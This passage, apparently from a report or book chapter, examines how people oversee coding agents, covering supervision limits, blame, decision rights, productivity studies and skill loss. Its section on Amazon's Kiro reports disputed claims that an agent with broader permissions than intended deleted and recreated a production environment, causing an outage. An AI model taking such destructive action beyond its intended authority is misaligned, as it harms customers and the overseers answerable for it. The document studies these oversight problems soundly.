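The combination also worked best on the recommender, although a gap of 8 points remained with Opus 4.6. Its two parts seem to work differently. A safety lead made it more likely that somebody tested the complete program and fixed what was wrong. The specification didn't increase testing, but apparently made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

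Giving one of the eight coders the duty and the right to change any file often helped. Telling all eight that they were responsible didn't reliably help, and many software teams do much the same when they declare that quality is everybody's job.

These teams consisted entirely of Claude agents, so the results apply to teams that include people only by analogy. People talk outside official channels, care about their reputations and will still be working together next month, which might make them more willing to speak up. But they can also check less carefully when they know somebody else is checking. Three people who each catch 60% of faults, independently of one another, would together miss only 6.4%. If relying on the others lowers each person's rate to 25%, they would together miss about 42%, slightly more than the 40% that one careful person would miss alone.

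Naming someone to test the finished export against a real account takes little effort, so the accounting team could reasonably copy the idea without waiting for an experiment on people. However, the safety lead in the experiment had time to do the job, and someone given the same role with fifteen pull requests waiting might not.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Span of control is the number of subordinates that one manager can supervise, and the same limit applies to agents. Suppose an agent works for *N* minutes before it needs a person, who then gives it *I* minutes of attention. If switching between agents takes no time, the most agents that person can keep busy is

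$$\frac{N+I}{I}$$

An agent that works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention allows a span of five, but this counts only the attention it needs along the way. In the original invoice export example, briefing, checking and expected repairs took 47 minutes. If the agent worked for 40 minutes, the span would be 1.9. If it worked for four hours and the human work still took 47 minutes, the span would rise to about six. Even then, the developer could finish only ten such changes in an eight-hour day, and running more agents would only leave more changes waiting for review.

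Few measurements exist, and most cover keeping agents running. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents at Microsoft's research organisation. Most worked with two to four sessions at once, and eight said three was typical. Their highest counts ranged from three to eight, except for one person who described handing small, isolated jobs to 20 cloud sessions.

The same researchers built a tool that plans parallel work and shows which agents need attention. In an experiment, 16 colleagues each had 20 minutes to work on six small coding tasks with the tool and 20 minutes to work on six without it. With the tool, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the average number of completed tasks from 4.19 to 5.69. Participants also found it much easier to notice when an agent had finished or needed them.

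Participants' sense of control hardly changed, averaging 3.94 out of 7 without the tool and 4.31 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Their ratings of how well they redirected agents that had gone wrong hardly changed either. The experiment also left out code review and merging. It therefore gives a rough idea of how many agents a person can keep busy, but doesn't show how many they could answer for.

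Individual accounts of running agents in parallel vary widely. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, repeats Simon Willison's remark that running four agents leaves him exhausted by 11 a.m. Duthu (2026), in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, limited himself to two agents in March but was sometimes running a dozen by June, with less strain. He found that the bottleneck had moved to review. His account describes one person's experience and appears on the blog of Mergify, which sells software for merging code.

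Some of the developers Park and colleagues studied pass part of the supervision to other agents. This may let a person run more agents, but she then has to answer for checks she never saw. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can check. It warns that this can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it, so a team should probably set a limit while things still appear to be going well.

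### The moral crumple zone

An approver who has passed that point may still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term compares the person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the system's reputation rather than the people inside.

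*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish on an aircraft accident that arose from the interaction between the pilots and the automation. The autopilot hadn't malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so only the pilots were left to blame. In software, the user of an AI tool can likewise be blamed for a failure when the tool behaved as documented.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a person who reviews 300 of an agent's proposals a day. An eight-hour day allows 96 seconds for each. The book treats this reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed. It argues that approving a proposal doesn't transfer accountability from the organisation to the reviewer, but adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the two.

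The concept shouldn't excuse everyone who approves a bad change. If the colleague who approved the invoice total had a free afternoon and the right to refuse, she was to blame for spending only four minutes on the review. If she had fifteen other changes to review and a manager asking why the queue was so long, most of the blame belongs to whoever arranged the work that way. An investigation should find out what she could have known, how long she had and what would have happened if she had refused.

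People may not automatically blame an AI system or its developer more when the system limits their choices. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. An AI system let some of them choose from all six possible actions and limited others to four, two or one. Participants with fewer options held the AI and its developer no more responsible than those with more options did. A software developer whose agent presents a single plan and an "approve" button is in a similar position, although she can usually refuse.

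### Amazon's Kiro disruption

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own coding agents had played a part in at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Amazon published a rebuttal. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* sets out the newspaper's report, which relied on anonymous employees, and the company's response. Together with Amazon's own post, it gives the following picture:

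| | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let an agent called Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Misconfigured access controls caused the disruption, and the involvement of AI was a coincidence |
| How serious it was | A 13-hour interruption in December 2025 | A "brief" interruption to one cost-tracking service in one region, with no customer enquiries |
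| What the agent could do | It had the same permissions as its operator, and nobody else had to approve | The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Whether it happened twice | Yes, with another Amazon coding tool | No second event affected AWS |

GeekWire later reported that, according to a spokesperson, the other incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So it is largely undisputed that the incident happened, but too few details are public to learn much from it.

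The newspaper's sources give reasonable evidence that Kiro made the December change, and Amazon doesn't deny this in its post. The sources don't establish that agents cause more outages than people do, and Amazon said it had seen no evidence of that. Amazon has the relevant records, and its account establishes that the access controls were wrong and that it later required peer review for access to production. But Amazon also sells Kiro, so it had an obvious interest in calling the cause "user error".

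These accounts conflict less than the argument over them suggests. An agent had permission to do more than anyone intended, and no second person had to approve its actions. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand, but someone typing the command herself would have known that she was deleting the environment. Neither account makes clear whether Kiro asked before deleting it or, if it did ask, what the engineer saw.

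Without that fact, nobody outside Amazon can judge the engineer's share of the blame. "User error" could mean a mistake by the engineer who started Kiro or by whoever gave that role its permissions. The missing second approval was probably a management decision. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leaders had also set a goal of 80% weekly use for the tool. If the engineer didn't know how far the permissions reached and was under pressure to use the agent, blaming the engineer alone would come close to what Elish describes. The new peer-review rule at least changed the process instead of relying on engineers to be more careful.

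A separate dispute followed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said AI was involved in only one of the incidents, in which an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It again described the cause as user error, unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". In a case like this, the engineer has the authority to ignore the advice but may have no quick way of knowing that the wiki is out of date.

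### Decision rights for a team of five

The accounting team can settle most of these questions before an incident by writing down who is responsible for each decision. Suppose the team has a product manager, a team lead, a senior developer, a developer and an operations engineer, who is on call this week. The senior developer is also the safety lead. She writes a one-page specification of what must never happen to a customer's invoices, tests each finished feature against real accounts, and may change any file to fix a problem.

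Whoever approves a decision answers for it. If fixed checks approve a change automatically, the person who maintains the checks answers for the result. Nobody approves their own work, so the team lead reviews the senior developer's changes. The team lead also stands in when an approver is away. The AI reviewer can stop a merge, but its approval never counts as human approval.

Approvers also need enough time. If a risky change takes an hour to review and five are already waiting for the senior developer, the agents start no new work in those areas until she has caught up.

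| Decision | Proposes | Approves | Is told | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the export contains | Developer or agent | Product manager, after asking the finance department | Senior developer | Team lead |
| The plan for an ordinary feature | Agent | Developer | Product manager | Senior developer |
| Merging a new label or layout | Agent | Fixed checks, which the developer maintains | Developer, in a daily list | Any of the five, or the AI reviewer |
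| Merging a change to invoice queries, tax or access rules | Agent or developer | Senior developer | Product manager and operations engineer | Team lead, or the AI reviewer until a person has answered its objection |
| Running a command on live data | Agent or developer | Operations engineer, after seeing a preview | Team lead | Senior developer |
| Releasing a feature to customers | Developer | Operations engineer | Product manager | Any of the five |
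| Switching off a faulty feature | Anyone | On-call engineer, alone | Everyone, afterwards | Nobody |
| Giving an agent more authority | Developer, with audit results | Team lead | Everyone | Any of the five |

When the customer complains at two in the morning, the on-call engineer switches off the total without waking anybody. The next day, the senior developer explains why she approved the query and whether she tested it on an account with a credit note. Nobody asks the on-call engineer to explain the code, which he had never seen. The product manager contacts the customers who downloaded a wrong total.

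## What shared work yields in output, quality and human skill

The accounting team could follow its table of decision rights perfectly and still get worse results than its people or its agents would have alone. Complementarity means that people and agents together do better than either would alone. This is a stricter test than whether AI helps people, because a developer can do much better with an agent than without one and still do worse than the agent would alone.

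In the earlier example of 200 audited changes, the team fails the test because it would have lost less by writing everything by hand. It would have passed if its reviewers had made the best use of what they could see.

### What experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different scoring, it uses Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower.

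| Person and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, on decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, on creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

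In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 results, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

The last two rows matter more for a team whose agents keep improving. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

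A little algebra shows why that judgment has to improve as the AI does. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and the person corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but spoils a share *f* of its right ones. Their joint accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)c - af$$

This is higher than *a* only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The person has to be 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one if the AI is right 73% of the time, and 19 times as likely if it is right 95% of the time. On the hotel reviews, if people corrected 30% of the wrong answers, they must also have overruled about 17% of the right ones.

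Rejecting a sound change does less harm in code review, because it usually wastes time without making the released code wrong. But if an agent becomes clearly better than its reviewers at interface changes, their edits to those changes could make the product worse.

### Why these averages say little about coding agents

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis couldn't have written the invoice export. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, and in over 95% of the set-ups the AI advised and a person made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. The analysis also had to leave out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, where working together might help most.

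An update by the same researchers addresses the age of the systems but not the other problems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments on generative AI, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

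Results were better in experiments where people and AI divided the work. This is encouraging for a team in which the developer defines access rules and the agent writes the code, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' reading. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so much of it must concern models older than the ones teams now use.

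So a team can't assume that adding a reviewer to an agent, or an agent to a developer, combines the strengths of both. It also can't choose "the better of the two", as these analyses do, without first knowing which is better at each kind of work.

### METR's slowdown and what happened next

In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list real tasks from their own projects, 246 in all, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

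The result is now mainly of historical interest. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. The experiment covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
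| First study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR doesn't trust the estimates much, because AI had become too popular with developers for the experiment to work. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

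This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI cuts the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 60% on the other 40. Overall, it saves 27%. If she keeps 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps most out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only 13%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tasks without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster.

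METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of technical workers published in May 2026 (METR, 2026). The workers' median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first study had been.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up work and how much value it adds can differ even when both are correct. METR distinguishes the time AI saves on the tasks people used to do, the time it saves on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. The accounting team's tool for finding duplicate customers might take 10 hours to build by hand and 1 hour with an agent. If the tool is worth only 2 hours of work, the team would never have built it by hand. With the agent, the team spends 1 hour on a tool worth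 2, so it gains 1 hour even though the job was done ten times faster.

The latest method avoids the problem of choosing tasks by giving everyone the same one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, each participant was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, and spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which makes recruiting easier but means that the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The task's result could also be measured in running time, unlike the results of most product decisions.

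### Assistance compared with full delegation

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot, which suggested code and answered questions, with a coding agent called OpenHands. Twenty students, most of them with several years of professional experience, worked with each tool for 40 minutes. None had used a coding agent like OpenHands before.

The participants solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. The tasks they solved took an average of 25.1 minutes of their time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. Much of the difference came from chores such as installing the right version of Python, which they had to do themselves with Copilot.

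It is unclear whether the agent saves time, because Chen and colleagues counted all the time from start to finish for Copilot but left out the time the agent spent working. With that time included, tasks took 27.9 minutes with the agent, slightly longer than with Copilot. The developer gains only if she does something useful while she waits, and one participant described "just kind of sitting there". The comparison is also based on only about 5 successes with Copilot and 12 with the agent.

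People lost some of their grasp of the code when they used the agent. More than half said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although the overall preference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.07). One participant said that with Copilot, "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand the changes". Another, using the agent, was surprised to find ten new files of more than 1,000 lines each. Participants found the agent less mentally demanding and felt it let them do things they couldn't have done before, but they tended to prefer Copilot for future work.

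The experiment also hints that people and agents complement each other. The researchers picked problems that the agent had failed to solve alone in an earlier evaluation, and people working with it solved 60% of their tasks. But an agent that fails once may succeed on a second attempt without help, and nobody in the study worked without AI. Copilot has also gained agent features since the spring of 2025, so the two products now differ much less than the two ways of working do.

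### More code than finished software

Faster tasks should eventually mean more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI privately. After adopting autocomplete, then agents that work alongside the developer, then agents that work on their own, developers had increased their activity by these multiples:

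| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that each stage of production needs human work that AI hasn't made much faster, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for extra human effort. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, is

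$$Y=\left(\tfrac12X^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

*X* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort that turns it into a product, and both start at 1. If *X* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output *Y* rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to 1.26. But if the team also gets 50% more out of the human stage, output rises to 1.80. On these assumptions, a better way of checking invoices against customer statements would raise output far more than a faster agent would.

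Releases are an imperfect measure of output, though. A company that releases its product every two weeks will make 26 releases a year even if each contains twice as many features. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. These data exclude improvements to existing apps and the software that many companies write for themselves.

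A study of 718 firms supports the idea of a bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry through to software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision. The company that doubled its pull requests avoided some of this delay by giving fewer of them substantive human review.

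A team that wants to know what its agents contribute should measure how customers use and respond to the work, for example by counting how many people download an invoice export and how many of them complain about it.

### Learning with and without AI

A productivity study ends when the task does, but the task's effect on the developer's skills can last longer. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for Anthropic with 52 mostly junior developers. Each completed a short task using an unfamiliar Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

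People who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. AI use weakened their understanding of concepts, their code reading and, most of all, their debugging. It didn't save significant time on average. People who delegated the whole task finished sooner but were among those who learned least.

Some people in the AI group learned about as much as those without it. They worked in one of three ways:

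- They asked only about concepts, and wrote the code and fixed the errors themselves.
- They asked for explanations along with the code.
- They let the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result.

People who learned little had handed everything to the AI, handed over more and more over time, or repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors. Only a few people worked in each of these ways, and they chose their own approach, so the more curious developers may simply have asked more questions. The trial is good evidence that access to AI reduced learning on average, but weaker evidence that telling people to ask about concepts would prevent it.

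The finding is also narrower than some of the headlines about it. Critics quoted by InfoQ (2026) point out that the trial measured how people learn something new, not how AI affects programmers in general. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people would remember six months later. The participants used an assistant that answered questions, whereas a coding agent leaves the developer with even less to do, so its effect on learning might be larger.

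The trial supports keeping some work as practice for new colleagues. Someone learning the invoice code should probably write the query herself and ask the agent questions about it. A developer who already knows that code loses little by giving the export to the agent.

### Code that belongs to nobody

People may also feel that code they didn't write isn't theirs. He and colleagues cite Martin-Lopez and colleagues' study of AI assistants, *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), as evidence that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding and their sense of ownership.

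In an experiment reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 45% of the code they submitted to be their own, compared with 81% for students who could use Google but not AI. More than a third of the ChatGPT group would have named the tool as a co-author or the main author.

*Is This Code Mine?* (2026) reports on 33 students whose agents wrote most of their projects. The typical student read 30% of the generated code before committing it, and 15 read a fifth or less. One accepted code "without analyzing the code itself" if it worked. Students who read more felt more ownership and reported knowing the code better, though the correlations were moderate (0.43 and 0.35). Reading may create a sense of ownership, or students who already cared about the project may have read more of the code.

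Students with a deadline and no customers have little reason to read code that works, so professionals may well do better. A low sense of ownership isn't a fault in itself. The senior developer can take responsibility for the invoice query without feeling that it is hers if she understands it.

### Cognitive debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, uses the term cognitive debt for the loss of understanding across a team. As Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Tours*, defines it, a team has cognitive debt when its shared understanding has worn away, or never existed, and nobody can confidently explain how the system works or predict what a change will do. (Other researchers use the same term for a decline in one person's mental engagement and skills, which is a different problem.)

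*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of debt by where each is found. Technical debt is in the code, intent debt is in missing documentation, and cognitive debt is in people's heads. In the accounting product, a tax calculation copied into three files is technical debt. If nobody recorded why the export leaves out cancelled invoices, that is intent debt. If no one can say whether changing the export's query would also alter the monthly tax report, that is cognitive debt, and the team can have it even if the code is tidy and passes every test.

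People still need to understand the system, even though an agent can read the query and explain it in a minute. That explanation is often enough for questions about what the code does, but an agent can't find a reason that nobody wrote down. Somebody also has to recognise a wrong explanation, and an engineer on call at two in the morning has to know which question to ask.

The team doesn't need to understand everything, though. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what people understand and what their work requires them to understand. By that definition, a team has very little cognitive debt from a disposable script that nobody understands, but a lot from access rules that only a former colleague understood.

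Storey's *Cognitive Tours* describes a prototype for closing the gap, which lets a team build guided paths through a system that link users' needs to design decisions, code, tests and open questions. AI suggests stops on the tour and flags those that may be out of date, while people decide what matters and check that the links are right. The paper demonstrates the tool on the tool's own code, which doesn't test whether it helps.

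A team can do something similar without a tool. If reading each agent change closely takes an extra 15 minutes, a team with 40 changes a month spends 10 extra hours understanding code it may never need to touch again. If all five team members instead meet for half an hour a month while one explains a risky part of the system, that takes two and a half hours in total. The team recovers that time if the session shortens one outage by half an hour for all five. A different person should explain each month, since preparing the explanation probably teaches more than listening to it.

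### Whether supervisors lose the skill they need

Bainbridge argued that operators who stop running a plant lose the skill to take it over, and people now often make the same argument about coding agents. Anthropic makes a version of it in its account of the skill-formation trial, saying that people will still need the skills to catch errors and guide AI systems. The argument holds only if people who rely on AI end up with less skill, supervision requires the skill they lack, and nothing else makes up for it.

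The evidence for the first step is decent for beginners but thin for everyone else. The trial shows that developers learn less about something new, but not that a developer with ten years' experience forgets how to debug. *AutoAnalysis* notes that its experiments don't establish what happens to skills over time. The claim by He and colleagues that sustained reliance on AI can erode the ability to check its output rests on a conceptual framework, which proposes how this could happen but doesn't measure it.

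The second step is better supported than it might seem, because the widest gap was in debugging, and reading code suffered too. Both are close to what a reviewer does when she looks for a missing condition in a query. If AI had mainly weakened people's memory for command names, it would hardly matter to her work.

People who doubt the argument reply that the work has changed and that developers' skills will change with it. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) claims that evaluating code has replaced writing it as a developer's primary skill. Some evidence suggests the work is moving in that direction. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, developers moved their planning into files that the agent reads automatically, and said that checking the agent's work took up much of the time they had saved on writing.

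The reply is right about part of supervision. To find the mistake with the credit notes, someone had to know that an export should match the customer's statement and choose an account that would expose the error. Neither requires skill at writing code. If a team trains people to define acceptance criteria and design such checks, those skills will probably stay useful longer than knowing the details of a Python library.

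But people can't learn to evaluate code instead of learning to program. Among the 14 developers whom the same study observed, people understood code if they had written it or if it followed conventions they shared, and seniority made no comparable difference. The study is small, but years of experience may not be enough for a reviewer to understand code in an area where she no longer writes any. A team may still be able to preserve some understanding by making its agents write in a consistent style, since shared conventions helped the developers understand code they hadn't written.

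The most direct test would randomly assign reviewers to keep writing code in an area or to stop, then compare the share of inserted faults each group catches. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50%, researchers would need about 93 inserted faults in each group. At five faults a month, the accounting team would need just over three years to collect all 186, while a company with several hundred developers could do it in weeks.
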